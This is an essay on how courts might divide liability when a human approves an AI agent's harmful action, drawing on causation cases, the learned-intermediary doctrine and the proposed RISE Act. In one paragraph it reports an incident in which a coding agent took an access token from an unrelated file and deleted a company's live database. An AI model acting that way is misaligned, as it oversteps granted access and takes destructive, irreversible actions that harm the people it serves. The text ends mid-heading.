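# Human approval of AI agent actions: intervening causes and the moral crumple zone

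## Causal chains, intervening acts and approval prompts

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and buying things. Many agents stop at certain points and ask a person for consent before continuing. Each such stop is an approval step, and the person who answers is the approver. The most familiar kind of approval step is the permission prompt, an on-screen box where the user allows or refuses one action.

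If an approved action does harm, the developer (whoever built the agent and designed its approval steps) can argue that responsibility lies with the person who looked at the action and approved it. Drug makers have a settled version of this argument, since they generally meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. Critics answer that many approvals are nominal because the person lacked the information, time, skill or authority to refuse. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who absorbs the blame for an automated system in this way a "moral crumple zone". Whether the developer's argument succeeds in court depends on causation rules that judges developed in cases about stolen vans, badly parked trucks and smoke alarms.

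Suppose a freelance programmer maintains the server of a bakery that takes orders online. The programmer asks a coding agent to delete some old test files. The agent proposes a delete command, which is displayed in an approval prompt, and the programmer clicks "allow". The command targets a directory one level too high and deletes the bakery's order records.

### Two questions about cause

The bakery sues the developer. A court would analyze the claim in two steps, which Judge Raker (2009) set out for Maryland's highest court in *Pittway Corporation, et al. and The Ryland Group v. Stephon Collins*. The first step is to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the injury, meaning that it actually helped to produce it. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" that conduct. Removing either the faulty command or the click would have saved the records,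 so both are factual causes. Where several careless acts combine, Maryland courts ask instead whether each was a "substantial factor", and both would pass that test too.

The second step is to decide whether there is proximate cause, a connection close enough for the law to hold the defendant liable. Raker treats this as a policy question about limiting liability, and the answer depends mostly on foreseeability. The programmer's click is an intervening act, which is something a later actor does between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Most intervening acts leave the first actor liable. The developer has to show that the click was a superseding cause, an intervening act that relieves the first actor of all liability.

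That defence matters only if the developer was at fault. The developer may have a better argument one stage earlier, that it did nothing wrong because showing a clear prompt before every dangerous command is reasonable care. Lost data raises a separate difficulty because, as Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the law has long given more weight to injuries to life and body than to commercial interests. We assume here that the court will compensate the bakery's kind of loss.

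### The American tests

Many US courts take their test from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Section 442 lists six considerations. Three of them weigh against the developer. The click led to the same kind of harm that a faulty delete command threatens. It was hardly extraordinary, since "allow" was one of the prompt's two options. It also arose from the developer's conduct, because the developer's software displayed the prompt. Two more weigh weakly in the developer's favor: the click was a third person's act, and it may have wronged the bakery in a way that makes the programmer liable. The last is how blameworthy the click was, which would differ between a programmer who clicked through at the end of a long day and one who read a warning about live data and ran the command anyway.

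Section 447 narrows the defence further. Negligence does not make a later act a superseding cause if the first actor should have realised that someone might act that way, if a reasonable person would not find the act highly extraordinary, or if the act was a normal consequence of the situation the first actor created and was not extraordinarily negligent. A careless click seems to meet all three conditions, and a developer that logs how often its users click "allow" can hardly claim it did not expect another approval. California has accepted these rules, according to Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, which reproduces the state's jury instruction. The Alaska Supreme Court has held that a superseding cause relieves a negligent actor only in exceptional cases.

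Raker discusses two precedents on when a later act relieves an earlier actor of liability. In one, a driver parked a tractor trailer where it blocked the view of the road, and two other drivers collided. Their carelessness did not relieve the trailer's driver of liability, because anyone could have anticipated it. In the other, a hotel employee left a van unattended with the keys in the ignition, and a patient who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital stole it and hit a car. The hotel was not liable because, although the theft was predictable, the way the thief drove was not. An approval prompt that shows a cryptic command and hides its effect seems much closer to the case of the parked trailer.

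Section 452 of the same Restatement may be the developer's most promising text. Under its general rule, a third person's failure to prevent a harm that the first actor threatened is not a superseding cause. But the section makes an exception where the duty to prevent the harm has shifted, through lapse of time or otherwise, to the third person. The developer would have to argue that the programmer became fully responsible for checking when the prompt appeared. That argument is hard to make when the prompt is a box showing one line of code. It would be easier if a company with its own reviewers had agreed by contract to test every command before running it.

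The Restatement (Third) reaches much the same result more directly. Its preferred phrase is "scope of liability", as Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* explains, and its section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies that standard where an independent act also caused the harm. Releasing an agent that writes bad delete commands is careless because somebody will run one and lose data. The bakery's loss resulted from that risk, whether or not anyone clicked to approve the command.

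Much then depends on how broadly one describes the risk. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe it in general terms and AI developers to argue that the particular chain of events was too novel to foresee. Abungu thinks the developers' argument misallocates responsibility, because developers chose designs that trade predictability for performance, but would still decide proximate cause by looking closely at the facts of each case.

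Even if someone approved an agent's action maliciously, the developer would not automatically escape liability. In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab*, as the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts, an appeals panel reasoned that a criminal act does not break the causal chain if the act was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a situation much like an approval step. A personnel official had reviewed an employee's file and dismissed the employee after hostile supervisors supplied damaging reports. The hospital argued that the official's own judgment broke the causal link between the supervisors and the dismissal. The Court disagreed. *Staub wins at Supreme Court*, on Whistleblowers Blog, quotes the passage that describes a superseding cause as a "cause of independent origin that was not foreseeable". The Court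 also objected that the hospital's rule would let an employer shield itself from liability for the supervisors' actions by isolating an official and asking for a review of the file. That objection applies fairly well, though not exactly, to a person who reviews an agent's command line, because the supervisors intended the dismissal and no developer intends an agent to erase a bakery's orders.

None of this guarantees that the bakery wins. In *Pittway* a storm had cut the power to a rented house, and a smoke alarm without a backup battery stayed silent when a candle started a basement fire that killed two boys. The alarm's makers blamed the landlords, who had built windowless rooms in the basement, and the family, whose children had slept there with a candle burning. The trial judge dismissed the case against the makers. Raker's court held that the dismissal came too early because the complaint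 supported two readings. Either the silent alarm had led to the kind of deaths that alarms exist to prevent, or the deaths came from an unlikely combination of events that had built up over nearly ten years. A jury decides proximate cause unless the facts allow only one inference. The approval click will therefore seldom end a lawsuit against a developer at the outset, though it may still persuade a jury.

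### Free, deliberate and informed

British courts and legal philosophers often take a different approach. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges who appeal to "common sense" about causes rely on principles that can be spelled out. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, reduces them to two: people pick out as the cause whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, and they give human choice a special status. Under the second principle, a person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection with an earlier event, provided the person intended to exploit the situation that event created.

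The proviso about intention weakens what at first looks like the developer's best theory. Nobody forced the programmer, who clicked on purpose with the command in plain view, but the programmer meant to delete test files and had no wish to exploit a faulty command to destroy the bakery's records. A programmer with a grudge against the bakery who spotted the error and clicked because of it would break the chain. Carelessness alone does not break it, unless it was so unusual as to count as abnormal.

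The meaning of "informed" is unsettled even in criminal law, where the formula has most force. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), England's Court of Appeal (Criminal Division) considered the death of Peter Farquhar. Field had supplied him with whisky, hoping he would die, and Farquhar drank it willingly, knowing what it was. An earlier panel had held that Farquhar's choice was uninformed because he did not know Field's purpose. The 2026 court disagreed, found the murder conviction unsafe and gave the prosecution leave to take the point to the Supreme Court. It accepted, though, that the case would have been straightforward murder if Field had secretly given Farquhar a sedative to make the whisky deadly.

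The analogy is loose, since the programmer's choice harmed a bakery rather than the person choosing, as Farquhar's did. Still, it suggests that whether a choice is informed depends more on knowing what the thing is and how dangerous it is than on knowing the supplier's motives. A programmer who can read the command but cannot see which directory it will affect is closer to the drinker with the hidden sedative.

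Many scholars reject the whole approach. Honoré's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, reports the complaint that such criteria are too vague to settle hard cases, and that courts should instead ask directly who should bear the risk. One proposal is to place the risk on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. In the bakery case, that is probably the developer, which can add a check on delete commands once, whereas users have to stay alert at every prompt. The answer could change if the programmer alone knew that the server held live records.

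### Dividing the loss

Looking for a single responsible cause made more sense when fault was all or nothing. Most US states now use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party at fault a percentage. In *Staub*, the Court treated the official's decision as a proximate cause too, and observed that injuries commonly have several. Syfert's *Staub v. Proctor Hosp* records that later courts still quote that observation.

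Suppose the bakery loses $200,000. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the programmer and 10% on the bakery, which kept no backup. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the bakery may collect both defendants' shares from either one, who can then seek contribution from the other. If the click is a superseding cause, the developer is not liable, and the programmer's share of the fault rises to 75% and the bakery's to 25%.

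| Rule | Developer pays | Programmer pays | Bakery bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $120,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Several liability, programmer has no money | $120,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability, programmer has no money | $180,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Click supersedes | $0 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Click supersedes, programmer has no money | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

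Superseding cause still matters because, as in the last row, it can leave a victim who never saw the prompt with nobody to collect from. If the programmer were an employee, the employer would normally be liable for the programmer's share, and the firm that deployed the agent might be liable for a further share because of the conditions under which its staff approved commands.

Careless approval reduces the approver's own claim far more than a third party's. Suppose the same command also destroys a project of the programmer's worth $50,000, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the programmer. The programmer would recover $35,000. At 60% fault, a court would award $20,000 in a state with "pure" comparative fault, but nothing in a state with a "modified" rule, which bars claimants who bear most of the blame. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under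 which almost any fault by the claimant defeats a negligence claim. The programmer may also have accepted terms of service that limit the developer's liability. The bakery accepted no such terms, and the programmer's carelessness does not reduce the total it may recover.

### One action, a plan, a standing permission

So far the programmer has approved one command, shown on the screen moments before it ran. This case favours the developer most, because the approver at least had a chance to see the act that did the harm.

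Agents also ask for approval of a whole plan or a batch of actions. The programmer might approve a plan labelled "tidy the server" that contains thirty steps, with the fatal one at number nineteen. The approval formally covers that step, but the programmer has less opportunity to notice it. If the harmful step departs from the plan, nobody has approved it. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a comparable case, in which a user tells an agent to make contacts around the Davos meeting and the agent commits the user to a sponsorship payment. The paper argues that courts should read the full log of instructions, tool calls and approval events. On this view, what matters most is whether the user had a real opportunity to check a large commitment on the screen before the agent entered into it.

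A standing permission is consent in advance to a whole class of actions, so no prompt appears for each one. If a programmer consents on Monday and the agent composes a bad command on Thursday, the agent's error comes after the consent, and the consent looks more like part of the background than an intervening act. The argument is then about whether the permission covered that action.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Permission to work in a test environment would not obviously cover either action.

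*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the provider answer for actions outside the scope of the agent's authority, and that the account holder answer for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. Most people who click too fast would not be responsible under this rule, because they would not have overridden the warnings knowingly.

### The law in late 2026

These are proposals, and the courts have so far decided only related questions. In August 2026, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a federal appeals ruling that an AI agent cannot itself violate US hacking law, although its user might. The ruling helps establish who is acting when an agent visits a website, but not who is liable when an approved action goes wrong. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a more relevant German ruling from June, in which the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries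 and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court was sceptical about shifting the burden of checking to users, but those users had approved nothing, so the ruling offers little guidance on cases where a user's approval is on record.

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* called the general question of liability for harm by agents "wide open". In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is the right framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. No ruling dividing responsibility between an agent's principal (the person or firm it acts for) and the human who reviews its actions appears to have made the news by early December 2026, though a settlement or an unreported trial-court order could easily have gone unnoticed.

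## The prescribing doctor: the learned-intermediary doctrine

With no ruling on AI agents to cite, a developer's lawyer would probably turn to the learned-intermediary doctrine, the rule about drug makers and prescribing doctors. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the phrase seems to have originated in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision. The doctrine offers developers less than they might hope, because it concerns only the duty to warn.

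### Who must warn whom

Most manufacturers have to warn the people who use their products, but makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices have to warn the doctor instead. Justice Groban explained in the California Supreme Court's *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) that once a maker adequately warns the doctor, it has met its duty and need not check that the warning reaches the patient. The doctor then has to tell the patient whatever matters to the decision. If the doctor doesn't, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker.

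Judge Wisdom gave the classic reasons for the doctrine in the Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals case from Texas. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. The doctor understands the drug and knows the patient, and so can make an "individualized medical judgment". In the Texas Supreme Court's *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2012), quoted in The Texas Lawbook, Justice Green added the practical reason that patients can get these drugs only through a prescriber or another authorised intermediary. The California court also worried that patients who read highly technical warnings without help might refuse treatment they need.

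Section 6(d) of the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) turns these reasons into a test. A drug or device is defective if its maker fails to give health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm" reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position, it has to warn the patient. A doctor's signature therefore protects the maker only if the doctor could have used the warning to reduce the risk.

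The doctrine does not make the doctor's decision a superseding cause. In *Himes* the court explained that the doctrine defines the scope of the maker's duty and is neither an immunity nor a defence. A maker that gives the doctor a poor warning has breached its duty to the patient, even though the doctor wrote the prescription. In the bakery case, the developer could at most use the doctrine to argue that it did not have to warn the bakery because it had warned the programmer about the agent's failings. That argument would not answer the bakery's main complaint that the agent wrote a bad command.

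Some judges have used language that sounds more causal. In *Peterson v. Parke Davis*, a 1985 Colorado appeals decision quoted in a brief by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, the court reasoned that when a doctor disregards the maker's warnings, it is the doctor's conduct that makes the drug unreasonably dangerous. This reasoning would help an AI developer only if its warnings were good enough to follow.

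### Would a better warning have changed anything?

Drug makers have a separate argument about causation, which they need only when their warning was inadequate. The patient still has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. If the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway, the maker can argue that the inadequate warning did not cause the injury. This argument concerns factual cause and does not depend on treating the doctor's decision as an intervening act.

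*Himes* tested that argument. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and her doctors tried at least nine drugs before Dr. Raymond Fidaleo gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She said she had been told only about short-term memory loss and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. Somatics, which made the machine, assumed for the sake of argument that its warning was inadequate and that the machine had caused her injuries. It still won in the trial court because Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. A federal appeals court saw evidence that he would at least have passed the warning on, and asked California's highest court whether that could be enough to establish causation.

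The California court held that a patient may prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it. The patient's own testimony is not conclusive, because by the time of trial the patient knows the outcome. A jury should also consider how ill the patient was, what other treatments the doctors had tried, and how much this one was likely to help. The court acknowledged that few prudent people would refuse a last resort that their doctor thought would save their life.

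Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complained that the ruling lowers the patient's burden and will lead to "outright speculation". The ruling does require the jury to answer two hypothetical questions, but the older approach also requires a hypothetical answer, from a doctor who may want to defend the original prescription. Most courts elsewhere have treated the patient's likely choice as irrelevant, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2024). The California court thought this consensus was weaker than Somatics claimed, because few of the decisions had directly considered a patient who would have refused.

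This matters for agents when the approver works for somebody else. Suppose the developer did not tell users that its agent sometimes picked the wrong directory, even though it knew. If warned, the programmer might still have gone ahead, but might also have told the bakery's owner about the risk, and the owner might sensibly have said no. Under reasoning like that in *Himes*, the developer could not end the case by proving that the programmer would still have approved the action. But the court limited its objective test to drugs and medical devices, so the bakery would be arguing by analogy.

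Inattentive approvers are a harder case. In *Reyes*, Wisdom relied on a Texas presumption that people read and heed adequate warnings. It helps the maker if the maker gave an adequate warning and the injured person if the maker didn't, but either side can rebut it. The presumption came from a case about a man whose can of refrigerant exploded while he was recharging a car's air conditioner. He admitted that he had not read the directions on the can, and the jury refused to find that the missing warning had caused his injury. Somatics similarly said at oral argument in *Himes* that Fidaleo had never read its materials, but the court left that question open. If a programmer had approved the last four hundred prompts in under a second each, a developer could use the log to argue that a clearer prompt would have changed nothing, and the bakery could use it to show that the prompt was a poor safeguard.

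### Where the protection ends

A maker that relies on the doctor has to give an adequate warning. In a later case, *McNeil v. Wyeth*, the Fifth Circuit explained that under Texas law a warning to doctors is adequate as a matter of law if it specifically mentions the injury in question. By that standard, "this agent may delete files outside the folder you name" would protect a developer much better than "AI can make mistakes".

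A warning to the doctor also doesn't rule out a claim that the product itself was badly designed. For drugs and medical devices, section 6(c) of the Restatement makes such claims hard to win. The patient has to show that reasonable providers who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe the product to any class of patients. Device makers are also protected by "comment k", an older passage in the Restatement (Second) about products that nobody can make completely safe. Horvath argues that courts' interpretations of comment k are making lawsuits less likely to push makers to produce and disclose information about risk. A coding agent is not a prescription product, so its developer would presumably face the ordinary rules on design defects. The bakery could then point to safer designs, such as a backup before every deletion.

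The mass-vaccination cases come closest to the problem of approval prompts. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. No doctor was present when she got the vaccine. The nurse had read the maker's package insert, but nurses at the clinic did not pass its warnings on. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the State of Texas from liability but contained no warning.

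The jury awarded $200,000 against Wyeth, the vaccine's maker, and the Fifth Circuit upheld its liability. Wisdom followed the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which a man had received the vaccine from a pharmacist during a mass immunisation programme. In both cases nobody had weighed the risks for the individual patient. Wyeth said it did not know how the clinic would dispense its vaccine, but Wisdom held it to an expert's knowledge of its own industry. A Wyeth witness testified that drug companies commonly knew how such clinics worked. The clinics dispensed vaccine in "assembly line" fashion, often without the time or staff for individual judgments. Wyeth also tried to rely on the signed form, but Wisdom replied that nobody can assume a risk they do not know about.

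A developer that knows its users approve one prompt after another without reading them is in much the same position as Wyeth. Wyeth could not rely on the legal category "prescription drug" once it had reason to know that no one was doing the prescriber's job. Approval fatigue could defeat the analogy between approver and prescriber in the same way, even where the approver is a professional. A maker can try to protect itself by contract. In *Mazur v. Merck*, another vaccine case, Merck had required the federal Centers for Disease Control to warn vaccine recipients, and the trial judge accepted that as reasonable care. A developer could require the companies that use its agent to train their reviewers, but it would be unwise to rely on a clause it knew they were ignoring.

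Some courts have made exceptions where the patient chooses the product and the doctor does less to weigh the risks. The New Jersey court cited a 1985 federal decision in Michigan that required the maker of an oral contraceptive to warn users directly. A New York court reached the same result that year for travel vaccines, because their maker knew that clinics usually gave them without meaningfully assessing the risks.

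In *Perez*, New Jersey added an exception for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. The plaintiffs said none of the advertisements mentioned the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The court decided that a drug maker that uses mass marketing to influence patients' choices should not be completely free of a duty to warn them.

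The Texas Supreme Court unanimously declined to follow New Jersey in *Centocor*. *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine* (Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012) quotes its holding that a maker which adequately warns prescribers has no further duty to warn patients. The disagreement is narrower than this holding suggests. The patient, Patricia Hamilton, had already decided with her doctor to take the drug when she saw the maker's informational video, as The Texas Lawbook reported, and the court left room for exceptions on other facts. Developers who sell agents directly to the public would find the New Jersey reasoning harder to escape, because their customers have no one in the doctor's role to consult between seeing an advertisement and buying.

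West Virginia's highest court went furthest, rejecting the whole doctrine in 2007 in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl*, partly because drug companies now advertised to patients. American Medical News (2012) quoted a lawyer who said only West Virginia and New Jersey had departed from the traditional rule. West Virginia's legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016, and the defence lawyers at Drug & Device Law now say it has support in all fifty states.

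Sometimes a manufacturer must warn an institution as well as the doctor. The maker of a surgical robot advised surgeons not to use it for prostate operations on patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery, according to an opinion on the Washington Courts website. Washington's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the maker also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the hospital is the deployer, which decides who reviews the agent's actions and how much time they get.

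### Asbestos, sand and sophisticated buyers

A supplier of bulk industrial materials such as asbestos or sand cannot easily warn every worker who will breathe the dust. Under the sophisticated-intermediary rule, it can sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning the business that buys the material, or by selling to a business that already understands the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court required the supplier to show that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. The same court stressed in *Himes* that this rule is distinct from the learned-intermediary doctrine, which applies to doctors.

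An industrial supplier has to show that it had good reason to trust a particular buyer to pass on warnings, whereas a drug maker does not usually have to show this about a particular doctor, because doctors are trained and licensed. In *Humble Sand & Gravel v. Gomez* (2004), which concerned sand for sandblasting, the Texas Supreme Court considered how dangerous the product was, what the buyer used it for, how serious the risk was, what warnings the supplier gave, how reliably the buyer would pass them on, and how burdensome it would be to warn the workers directly.

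This seems a better model for an agent that a developer sells to a company. No licence guarantees the competence of the company's reviewers, so the developer would need evidence of it. It might know whether the company trains them, how many actions each one approves in an hour, and whether any of them ever refuses one. Direct warnings are also much easier to give with software than with sand, because the developer controls the screen on which the approver reads them. A developer that can warn the approver at the right moment has less excuse for relying on the company to do it.

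### A radiologist and a homeowner

A radiologist and a homeowner might both approve what an AI system proposes. The radiologist reads chest X-rays with software that marks suspected pneumonia, and accepts or rejects each finding. The homeowner asks an agent to cancel any insurance the family no longer needs, and taps "confirm" when it proposes to cancel a policy. The policy turns out to cover the house, which then floods.

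| What the doctrine relies on | Radiologist | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Training to use the warning | Medical training, but often little knowledge of how the software fails | No relevant training |
| Knowledge of the individual case | The images and the patient's history | Family circumstances, but perhaps not what the policy number refers to |
| Control of access | The patient normally gets the reading through a clinician | The homeowner gets the agent directly |
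| An individual judgment | Possible, if workload allows | Possible, if the prompt is clear and one of few |
| A duty to the person at risk | A professional duty, which the patient can enforce by suing for malpractice | Usually none, and the homeowner is often the person at risk |

The radiologist easily meets some of these conditions. Training is the first that is hard to meet, because it has to match the way the product fails. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that overseeing these systems is a heavy burden for which doctors are poorly prepared. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's physical environment. A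 radiologist can judge whether a shadow on a lung looks like pneumonia, but cannot tell from one image that the software is responding to something else.

A good warning could help the radiologist know when to be suspicious, for example by disclosing that the developer had tested the software at only one hospital, or that results from portable X-ray machines were unreliable. A drug label gives the same kind of information when it names a dangerous combination of medicines. A general statement that the software sometimes errs does not put the radiologist "in a position to reduce the risks", because it does not help to pick out the bad results. Wisdom noted in *Reyes* that a warning about a rare allergy similarly means little to people who do not know they have it. Texas courts tended to excuse the maker in those cases, but with diagnostic software they might instead ask why the developer released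 something whose errors nobody could spot.

It has also become less certain that the doctor improves the decision. Medical Economics reported a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least twenty of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but made results worse where the AI alone did better. These are averages, so a radiologist may still catch a mistake that the software would have missed. But if software becomes better than the doctor at a task, it is harder to justify protecting its developer on the ground that the doctor is the better judge.

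Whether the radiologist makes an individual judgment depends on working conditions. Michigan Law reported that Price thinks clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective, or both. Software can also encourage doctors to approve things in bulk, as the surgeon in *Lowe v. Cerner* did by signing thirty orders at once. A radiologist with three minutes and the patient's earlier scans is much more like Wisdom's prescriber than one with ten seconds and a queue.

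The homeowner resembles the patient more than the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish between patients and doctors who use chatbots for advice on medicines. They think the doctrine may still protect the developer against failure-to-warn claims when the advice passes through a clinician, but the basis for that protection disappears when the chatbot advises the patient directly. They cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and trusted both about equally. The developer of the insurance agent also has no expert to rely on, so it has to give the homeowner any necessary warning.

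The homeowner does know some things better than the developer, including which building the family lives in. If the prompt read "Cancel flood and fire cover for your home at 14 Mill Lane?", the developer could fairly argue that it had warned the user directly, or that the user should bear much of the loss under comparative fault. Neither argument would be very convincing if the prompt read "Cancel policy HX-4471?". In both cases the developer would be relying on ordinary rules about users, and the learned-intermediary doctrine would add nothing. A spouse who co-owns the house would not have the claim that a patient has against a careless doctor.

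*Acting with AI* notes that California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Developers may therefore be more tempted to defend themselves by pointing to the consumer's approval of the action.

### Extending the rule to medical AI

Scholars disagree about how far the doctrine should apply when doctors use AI. *AI in Radiology* takes the simplest view, that device companies meet their duty by warning doctors, who are then responsible for understanding and explaining the risks. It also suggests that the doctrine prevents patients from suing device makers directly, but this overstates the protection, because *Himes* confirms that patients may sue over an inadequate warning to their doctor.

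A more careful proposal divides AI systems by whether the doctor can check their results. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and colleagues would hold the creators of autonomous systems liable for harm when providers use those systems properly. Clinicians would remain liable when they use assistive systems, whose results they can evaluate independently. Some developers have accepted such liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics assumes liability for injuries arising from its system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, according to a chapter in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024). The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would offer related protection to AI developers whose users are professionals.

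Opponents doubt that clinicians can make the independent evaluation that division depends on. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* calls the doctrine's use for clinical AI a "structural misapplication". It argues that when a language model invents a fluent chain of evidence, a clinician in realistic working conditions is less able than the developer to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation* accepts the doctrine as a useful analogy but argues that it fits less well when the hospital or the developer controls the conditions for effective oversight.

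Charlotte Tschider has made the broadest case against extending the doctrine. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that developers can use the people who supervise AI as shields against liability, and that contracts now push this role onto consumers who cannot understand the systems. *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (Tschider, 2025) warns that more injured patients will go uncompensated if courts rely on doctors' expertise and on federal regulators. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization still recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it.

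Part of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different products. If a program flags a known drug interaction and shows its source, a doctor can check the warning in a minute, but a doctor can't check a probability from an image classifier that way. The case for protecting the developer is reasonable for the drug-interaction program, if its warnings are good, but weak for the image classifier unless the developer can show that doctors catch its errors in ordinary use.

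The chapter in the *Research Handbook* found in 2024 that no court had directly addressed liability for healthcare AI. It also found that most courts had hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, apparently because they saw the doctor as making the final decision. This reluctance can protect a developer more than the learned-intermediary doctrine does, because it may defeat design claims as well as warning claims. Federal law can also block state claims against devices that have passed the strictest federal review, but only three AI devices had done so by 2024.

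Etkin and Joralemon, writing in June 2026, cite no ruling that applies the doctrine to medical software. A January 2026 decision from Alabama involved a physical device, and held that the distributor of a filter that doctors place in a large vein had no duty to warn the patient against leaving it in for too long (Mealey's, 2026). *Garcia v. Character Technologies* has more bearing on software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in that case that a chatbot can count as a product for design-defect claims. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. The judge had no intermediary to consider, because no professional stood between the chatbot and its user.

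## The RISE Act: a proposed shield for developers whose users are professionals

A statute could protect AI developers far more than the learned-intermediary doctrine does. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one in June 2025, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (S. 2081). It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, a developer's liability could depend on whether the professional read the agent's proposal before approving it.

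### Errors, users and conditions

Section 3 of the bill defines an error broadly, as any "output, action, recommendation, or material omission" that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete, if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm. The definition also covers a product's failure to do something it represents itself as able to do. The word "action" extends the definition to agents, though the adjectives fit some actions better than others. A tax return with invented figures is plainly false. Deleting the wrong folder is harder to call false, but it would probably count as failing at a task that the agent's developer advertised.

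The user must hold a licence or similar authorisation from a state or federal authority. The radiologist qualifies, but the homeowner with the insurance agent does not, and neither does the bakery's freelance programmer, because programmers generally need no licence. The immunity also covers claims by people other than the professional's client, so if an engineer used an AI product to design a balcony that collapsed, an injured passer-by presumably could not sue the product's developer either. "Developer" includes a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

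To earn the immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden system prompt and the developer's guidance to people who rate the model's answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of the product's known limitations, the known ways it fails, and the work it suits.

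After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails, the developer has 30 days to update these documents. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update proximately causes a harm after the deadline, although VentureBeat (2025) reported that missing the deadline is enough. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its tax agent sometimes overlooks rental income, and does not update the documents. A client harmed on March 20 cannot rely on the missing update, because the 30 days have not run out. A client harmed on April 20 can, but the developer may reply that the accountant never read the updates, so a timely one would have changed nothing. Drug makers make much the same argument about doctors who ignore their warnings.

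The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer's documentation could help a plaintiff prove recklessness, because a list of known failures is evidence of what the developer knew when it released the product. The developer would answer that it did not disregard the danger, because it warned people about it. That answer would be weaker if the developer had logs showing that most users approved everything within seconds and still added a "confirm all" button.

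Where the immunity applies, it would override state law, which governs most injury claims. People could still bring state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside professional use. In 2025 Congress was also considering a moratorium that would have stopped states from imposing restrictive rules on the design, performance and documentation of AI systems, and on liability for them. PYMNTS pointed out that Lummis's bill would displace only state liability rules, and only where licensed professionals use the product.

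### An accountant confirms a tax return

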